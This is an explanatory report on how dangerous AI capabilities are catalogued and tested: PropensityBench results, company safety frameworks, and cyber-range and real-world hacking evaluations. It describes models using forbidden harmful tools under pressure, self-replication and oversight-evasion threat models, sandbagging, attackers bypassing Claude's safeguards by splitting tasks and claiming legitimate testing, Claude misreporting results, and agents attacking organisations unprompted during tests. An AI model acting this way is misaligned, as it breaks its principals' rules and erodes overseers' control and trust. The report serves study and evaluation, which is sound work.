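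Researchers can look up what attackers have already done instead of imagining what an AI system might do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) did this for part of its list. It chose four areas where misuse could be catastrophic, the line between acceptable and harmful behaviour was clear, and future models could plausibly acquire the abilities.

For cybersecurity, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that real attackers use. It distinguishes tactics, such as getting into a system or gaining higher permissions, from the techniques that achieve them. For biological and chemical weapons, they adapted categories from a set of test questions called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. These categories include modifying viruses, obtaining chemicals and avoiding detection.

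The fourth area, self-proliferation, had no established list to borrow from. Sehwag and colleagues turned to biology. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, some stretches of DNA may spread only because they are good at getting themselves copied, and cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body. From examples like these, they derived seven entries:

1. understanding itself and its situation
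2. acquiring and managing resources
3. copying itself
4. dominating other agents
5. surviving or leaving a legacy
6. avoiding detection and interference
7. coordinating with other agents in undesirable ways

Sehwag and colleagues count 30 capabilities in their text but 50 in a summary table. The total of 30 matches eight biological entries, eight chemical ones, seven for self-proliferation and seven cyber tactics. The total of 50 probably includes individual cyber techniques instead of tactics, which would mean there are 27 techniques.

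ATT&CK records attacks that people have carried out, so nobody can dismiss its entries as science fiction, but it can't include a technique that only an AI system would think of until a system has used it. The biological method suggests abilities that would be new for software, but natural selection shaped cuckoos and cancer cells and did not shape language models. Sehwag and colleagues reply that models learn from human writing and human feedback, so some of these tendencies could carry over. That is a good reason to test models for the tendencies, but it is weak evidence that models have them.

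### Would models use the abilities on the list?

Sehwag and colleagues built their list to test propensity. They gave each model simulated tools that appeared to supply a dangerous ability, such as copying itself, and watched whether the model used them. This let them test models that didn't yet have the ability.

In each scenario, the model acts as an agent with a task and two tools that can supposedly complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. The safe tool returns an error every time the agent calls it properly, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the underlying system and not in its request. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool.

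The agent then receives up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure, with up to twelve turns to respond at each level. There are six kinds of pressure:

- a deadline
- financial losses
- an offer of more power
- a shortage of resources
- a threat to replace or restrict the agent
- a suggestion that nobody is watching

The senders also become more senior, starting with automated notices and ending with executives. Other AI models wrote most of the material, and a panel of 54 reviewers from 13 countries helped filter out incoherent scenarios. The final set had 979 scenarios, each combined with the six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks.

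A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it used the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four areas. The table gives the results for six of the twelve models. The last column gives the results when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure | Rising pressure | Rising pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
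| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The effect of the tool names is probably the most worrying result. In one case, the researchers renamed `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` to `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tool's function and the explicit warning given to the agent stayed the same, but changes of this kind nearly quadrupled o4-mini's score. This suggests that some models were reacting more to alarming words than to the consequences of their actions.

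The models also seemed to know the rules. When the researchers asked them whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time. A model's score correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with its general ability, as measured by its rating on LMArena, a popular ranking of chatbots. This estimate is rough because it is based on twelve models.

Some of the increase in harmful tool use under pressure could come from extra opportunities to use the tool. A model under rising pressure has up to 156 turns, compared with 12 at the starting level, and a single use is enough to count. However, models often switched to the harmful tool immediately after a new message, which suggests that the pressure did matter. Equally long runs with neutral messages would help separate the two explanations.

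The situation is also artificial. A real agent whose safe tool kept failing could often ask a colleague to repair it, and some models may have guessed that they were in a simulation. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that the test would be better with realistic tools and with pressure that responded to the model. The percentages describe the models of 2025, and developers have released much newer ones since.

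Average scores under pressure were higher for cybersecurity (55.5%) and self-proliferation (52.8%) than for chemical (43.5%) and biological weapons (34.1%). Sehwag and colleagues suspect that self-proliferation is too new a concern for developers to have trained models to refuse it, but say this needs more research. If they are right, a list can affect how models behave as well as what testers measure, because developers are more likely to train against a danger that somebody has named.

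### Which entries recur?

The table compares four of the lists. A dash means that a list has no clear entry for the ability.

| Ability | Omohundro | Bostrom | Shevlane and colleagues | Sehwag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting money or other resources | Resource acquisition | Economic productivity; hacking | Part of self-proliferation | Resource acquisition and management |
| Breaking into computers | A means to other drives | Hacking | Cyber-offence | Seven cyber tactics |
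| Improving AI systems | Self-improvement | Intelligence amplification | AI development | – |
| Surviving or copying itself | Self-protection | – | Self-proliferation | Self-duplication; survival |
| Knowing itself and its situation | Modelling itself | – | Situational awareness | Self-understanding and situational awareness |
| Making weapons | – | Technology research | Weapons acquisition | Sixteen biological and chemical entries |
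| Influencing or deceiving people | – | Social manipulation | Deception; persuasion; political strategy | Phishing, as a cyber technique |
| Long-term planning | – | Strategising | Long-horizon planning | – |
| Controlling or colluding with other AI systems | – | – | Running other systems, in self-proliferation | Dominating other agents; undesirable coordination |
| Protecting its goals from change | Goal preservation | – | – | – |

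Only resources and hacking appear in all four columns. The researchers used different methods, but they didn't work independently. Bostrom knew Omohundro's work, and by 2023 anyone writing about AI risk was likely to know the work of both. Some of the agreement must come from reading the same literature, so it is weaker evidence that these two are the safest predictions than agreement between independent researchers would be.

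The gaps in these lists may be more informative. Omohundro's list of drives leaves out manipulation because he was asking what a system would want, and manipulating people is only one way to get it. Sehwag and colleagues say little about persuasion because they built their list from four technical areas. Neither gap is evidence that manipulation is harmless.

### One ability, three different entries

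The ability to obtain money shows how much an entry can depend on the method used to draw up the list. In a 2013 article for Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro argues that almost any system could use money, since even the chess robot would benefit from buying chess books and hiring tutors. His entry, resource acquisition, covers money, energy and computing power without specifying how the system gets them. A tester with only this entry would probably check whether a model tries to obtain money when its task doesn't call for it.

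Humans can earn money or steal it, so Bostrom's method splits the ability to get money between two categories, economic productivity and hacking. A tester would need to measure separately how well a model does paid work and whether it can break into something like a simulated bank. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a system with plenty of money and only human-level persuasion could get AI researchers to help improve it. If so, a system might not need to start with the superpower Bostrom calls intelligence amplification.

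Shevlane and colleagues describe a threat model in which an AI system earns money from small online jobs or ransomware, spends it on cloud computing, and uses the computers to run many other AI systems. The tester wants to know whether a model can complete the whole sequence, so a model that earns a lot of money but can't rent a server fails.

One member of the reading group imagined a system that had one of these capabilities without the others. It only traded shares, but did it so well that it acquired trillions of dollars and gave its owners enormous power. Another member replied that people would shut down electronic markets before they tolerated this. A later commenter was more worried about a system that ran a shipping company, because it would know how to deal with the physical world.

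Suppose the trading system existed and traded legally, on its owner's instructions, without ever copying itself. It would count as highly capable under economic productivity. Omohundro's entry would apply only if the system sought more money than its owner intended. The system would not fit self-proliferation, and Shevlane and colleagues might well regard trading as one of the generally useful skills they deliberately left out. A model that stole fifty dollars to rent a server for a copy of itself would hardly count as economically productive, but it would have completed much of the sequence they describe.

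## Which capabilities do companies and governments track?

AI companies now list dangerous capabilities in documents usually called safety frameworks. Unlike the earlier lists by Omohundro, Bostrom, and Shevlane and colleagues, these commit the company to act. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company promises to protect the model better, restrict it or stop developing it.

Governments have started to give these promises legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give regulators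 a framework.

### The lists in force

The company lists are short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers three kinds of misuse, along with risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research.

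The table also lists the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess and the seven areas in which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| List | Version | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
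| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; stealth and situational awareness |
| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyber-offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | Cyber-offence; biological and chemical risks; persuasion and manipulation; autonomous AI research; deception and scheming; self-replication; collusion |

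All three company lists include weapons and automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can help experts make a new weapon.

Their thresholds for AI research differ more. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, which together equal a ninefold increase in scale. At double the pace, one year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

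OpenAI's highest threshold is either a superhuman research agent or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, that delivers a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If automation doubled the pace of progress at both companies, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but might not meet OpenAI's.

The EU code also has an appendix of capabilities that could contribute to the risks it names. This list is much closer to the one by Shevlane and colleagues. It includes deceiving people, long-term planning, self-replication, automating AI research and evading human oversight, as well as generally useful skills such as using tools, which Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out. A long list is less of a burden here because companies mainly use it to decide which risks to examine and don't have to set a threshold for every entry.

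### How does a capability get onto OpenAI's list?

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
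4. Net new: people could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Unlike the others, the second criterion depends on the state of testing, so a dangerous capability can fail it because nobody knows how to test for it. But OpenAI has a practical reason to require measurability, since it can't keep a promise to act at a threshold if it can't tell when a model has reached it.

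OpenAI puts some of the capabilities that fail the criteria in a second tier, called research categories. There are five:

- Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging in safety tests.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself and obtaining resources without human help.
- Undermining safeguards: for example, planting flaws in the code that is supposed to restrain the model.
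- Nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI puts some capabilities in the second tier for reasons other than the size of the harm. Nuclear weapons are there partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk on its own. Sandbagging is there because it does no direct harm but could make tests of every other capability unreliable.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these categories, some of which already affect its decisions. For instance, if a model sandbags, OpenAI says it may use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

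Google DeepMind first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum set of capabilities the model would need to cause it. In 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" for less severe but still significant risks. Confusingly, OpenAI uses "tracked" for its upper tier.

### Would self-replication meet the criteria?

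Self-replication illustrates how the five criteria work. OpenAI defines this research category as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using capabilities from the tracked categories. OpenAI says only that the threat models are not mature enough yet, so the following assessment is a reconstruction of how the criteria apply.

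**Plausible.** Copying a file harms nobody, so the copies would have to do something else to cause harm. The obvious next step is to break into computers, but OpenAI's definition excludes this because cybersecurity is already a tracked category. The copies could cause harm by other means, such as fraud, but how they would do so is much less clear than how hacking skill could lead to a disabled power grid.

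Companies and governments tend to track capabilities that they can measure. For example, a tester can give a model some money and a rented server and see whether it can copy itself. It is much harder to test whether the copies could survive for months while companies and police tried to delete them, although that ability matters more for severe harm.

**Severe.** A few copies running a small fraud would cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Karnofsky's calculation suggests how large numbers of copies could cause more, but he assumed human-level workers and an enormous amount of computing power.

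**Net new.** Self-replication probably meets this criterion. Computer worms copied themselves long before 2021, but they couldn't earn money, rent servers or work out a new plan when an old one failed.

**Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm would probably build up slowly, so it would meet this criterion only if people could no longer stop it. A company could close the accounts if every copy ran on its servers, but if the copies were spread over many countries and kept moving, people might not be able to find them all.

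Self-replication therefore meets one criterion fairly clearly and might meet another, but the case for the remaining three depends on threat models and tests that don't yet exist. This supports OpenAI's decision to put it in the second tier. The decision also leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because a model that copied itself by breaking into well-protected servers might already have crossed the cybersecurity threshold. That threshold wouldn't cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but good at earning money and renting computers.

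Shanghai AI Laboratory's decision to test for self-replication anyway is also reasonable, because an early test can show whether models are getting better at copying themselves even if nobody has agreed what score would indicate danger.

### Why do the companies disagree about persuasion?

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. Its main reasons were that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as ways to show where a picture or video came from. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and by investigating misuse.

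Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new version for its clearer categories and greater attention to autonomous replication, while others were worried.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company's definition covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind lists the capability because such misuse could reasonably lead to large-scale harm.

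The companies disagree partly about what counts as severe harm. A campaign that changed the result of an election could be among the worst uses of an AI model that year, even if it killed nobody and did no damage measurable in dollars. OpenAI's definition excludes such harm however persuasive the model is, so its decision to stop tracking persuasion is little evidence of how well models persuade.

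They also disagree about whether pre-release tests are useful. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study in which researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned some of them to interact with an AI model, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. The company still calls its threshold exploratory.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian law, says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This makes sense for propaganda campaigns, because a company can see when hundreds of accounts ask its model for similar political messages. But the company can't monitor a stolen model, and it may not notice one user manipulating one victim.

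The same document does list harmful manipulation among its main risks. It also uses a lower standard of severity, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In it, OpenAI sets three levels each for cyber-offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI now accepts manipulation as a risk it has to manage, while Google DeepMind has gone further by tying it to a capability threshold.

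### What happens when a model crosses a threshold?

OpenAI has two thresholds for each tracked category. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if, again without human guidance, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

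On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also used automated tests, but it still had to judge whether such results extended to "many" critical systems.

OpenAI had changed its development work before the announcement, after agents it was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

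OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new safeguards, including stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring of models' internal activity and actions. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

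OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with several limits:

- Only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber capabilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
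- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get refusals for a wider range of requests.
- A monitor can pause or stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised.

With a refusal rate of 91.5%, the model itself still let through about one request in twelve, so much depends on the other safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies trying to fix their own systems.

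Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is less clear. The 2025 version required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed down and added safeguards, mostly before the formal designation. But it continued smaller-scale training after deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. The framework describes the High standard but leaves the Critical standard for later, so outsiders had no published standard for checking the new safeguards.

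OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it said it would "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this plan as a rewrite. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still used the existing threshold when Astra came out, and the company's safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November included no new version, so the April 2025 text seems to have stayed in force.

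Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than "medium" risk. OpenAI now allows the release of a model rated High or Critical if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework* already rated risk before and after safeguards.

Google DeepMind's rules for misuse take effect later. When a model reaches a critical level for cyberattacks, the company protects its weights from theft, but it requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. For misalignment and automated research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which is a good reason to act during development.

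### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the protections required at each. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

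Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, though it has promised to stay in line with them in some cases where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and risk reports, some of which outside experts review.

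The argument is a reasonable objection to pausing alone for years, but it is weaker against a short pause to fix a particular problem. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 delayed some of its work but didn't stop the company from competing. However, a pause that short can't show what would happen if adequate safeguards took a year to build.

A promise that depends on what competitors do also protects least when competition is strongest. Each company can point to another that is less careful, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough.

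OpenAI and Google DeepMind also consider competitors' releases. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind considers whether similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk.

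### How good are the frameworks?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the overall score a company would get if it copied the group's best practice on each criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

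| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest for governance, perhaps because companies could borrow methods such as internal audits from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The low ceiling for risk analysis, by contrast, suggests that nobody yet knows how to analyse risks well.

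Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that weren't already on their lists. All of them scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and said they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. This wording makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a promise.

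The scores depend on SaferAI's choice of standard, which comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young industry would probably do badly by the standards of nuclear power. They also scored companies' documents, so a careful company with a vague document would do worse than a careless one with a detailed document. Anthropic's 34% was for a version of its policy that still included the pledge to pause.

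## How well can AI systems hack?

By December 2026, the best AI models could take over a well-protected simulated company network without human help. They had also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and written working exploits for them. It is much less clear how they would do against a company whose security staff were watching.

### The stages of an attack

A human attacker has four main jobs:

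1. Finding a flaw: in a program, or in the way someone has set up a system.
2. Exploiting it: using the flaw to run commands or read data.
3. Moving through the network: going from the first computer to others and gaining permissions, until the attacker reaches what he came for.
4. Staying unnoticed: doing all this without alerting the people who could stop it.

An alarm can end an attack at any point, so staying unnoticed matters from the beginning.

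The table gives average success rates on short, well-defined tasks. The figures come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tested the model in cooperation with OpenAI.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

There were only 22 of these tasks, so the percentages are rough, but evasion hardly improved. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI systems have improved so quickly at hacking partly because training favours skills that are easy to check. Evasion may be an exception because a program can easily check whether an exploit worked, but not whether an alert person would have noticed.

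Irregular also gave the models 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra did better on the challenges labelled "hard" (39%) than on the "medium" ones (30%), so the testers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which challenges it could solve. Neither model solved any in the top category.

In one of its successes, Astra found a new flaw in the part of a common browser that runs programs from web pages. But the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps such programs away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

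The expert-led tests that helped OpenAI rate Astra as Critical used harder targets. The experts could supervise the model but not give it any ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. In a separate test, Astra went from limited permissions to much greater control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

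Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI gave Astra the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no internet access. The targets may also have differed. Astra can apparently defeat some very well-protected software when given this much help, but nobody has shown that it can do so reliably.

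AI systems can therefore do the first three jobs on their own, at least in some settings. People still choose the target, pay for the computing power and find a way around the model's safeguards. A skilled human would probably help most with the fourth job.

### A 32-step attack

Short tasks don't show whether a model can keep an attack going, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 computers in four connected sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

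In the April 2026 results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, so most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three complete runs.

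In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

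The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be chance, because ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six. GPT-5.5 had scored 2 of 10 in an earlier round, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

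AISI also limited how much text a model could read and write in each attempt. An attempt by Opus 4.6 that reached the limit cost roughly $85. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, so an attacker with more money might get further.

### A harder network

The Last Ones was weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route through it. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better protected network with no planted route. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

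AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved this cybersecurity simulation in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and AISI told them nothing about how. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

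An error in the router's settings made the task easier, though. The models were supposed to break into the company's outer computers first, but they could reach protected internal services directly. They still had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test starting from outside and inside the network separately.

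AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that helps protect login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation.

### What a simulated network leaves out

The most important thing both networks lacked was a security team. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no human or AI system to respond to an attack.

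A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that made someone stop the attack. The chance of getting through all the steps unnoticed would be:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

A model that normally finished 60% of its attempts would then finish only about 12%. The 5% figure is invented, and some steps would be much more likely than others to set off an alarm. A model that knew about the alarms might also take more care to avoid them. Still, even a small risk of discovery at each step could turn a good score on an undefended range into a poor one.

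Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a similar warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review Zero Energy's design. Haigh said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

But the tests may also underestimate the models. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve these results. Haigh also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks. However, most organisations use cloud services, which the simulation lacked, so a model would face different obstacles there.

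AISI switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy because it wanted to measure capability. An ordinary customer who asks the public version of Astra to attack a company should get a refusal.

A range score is therefore useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it does not measure the probability that an attack on a real company would succeed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

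In real attacks, AI systems face the defenders that simulations leave out, but outsiders usually can't check what the AI did. The best-known early case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers who Anthropic believed were sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and got into a few. They told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing and divided the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

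Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the attacks. Claude looked for flaws, wrote exploits, moved through networks and sorted stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to breaking in.

Some security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would have let other companies check its claims or look for the same hackers. The hackers had also relied mostly on ordinary tools that anyone could get.

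The percentage is hard to interpret, too. If it counts individual actions, a simple program that tries thousands of internet addresses would also count as doing nearly all the work, even though a few human decisions may matter more. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

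The campaign is good evidence that capable attackers found an AI agent useful, but it only weakly supports the idea that the agent could have succeeded without them. A year later, Google's researchers found an agent that attacked websites without human approval, which suggests that people can do less of the work. However, that agent had an easier job because it looked for any site that hadn't installed an available security fix, while spies usually want to get into a particular organisation.

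The Jakarta Post reports that more recent victims of "AI-assisted" attacks include the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from help with a few lines of code to an agent that ran most of the operation. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have also attacked real organisations during tests, without anyone asking them to.

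### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. They often have the source code of their own systems, they don't need to hide, and they sometimes get access to a new model first.

There is already evidence that AI helps defenders. CSIS cites a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its own research platform for faulty settings. AISI found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

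These examples show that AI can help defenders find flaws and understand attacks. But a flaw stays open until someone installs the fix, which is a problem for software like PHP that is often out of date. Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a while, because they can work backwards from it to find the flaw, as the agent on the open server did. AI can therefore make careful organisations safer while putting those that are slow to install fixes at greater risk.

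Haigh advises dealing with flaws within hours instead of days, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He admits that most of his recommendations aren't new, but AI makes them more urgent because an attacker who can write an exploit overnight can use it before the next monthly update.

Early access to the best models is only a temporary advantage. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run a copy, remove its safeguards and use it without a company monitoring them. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly half the cost.

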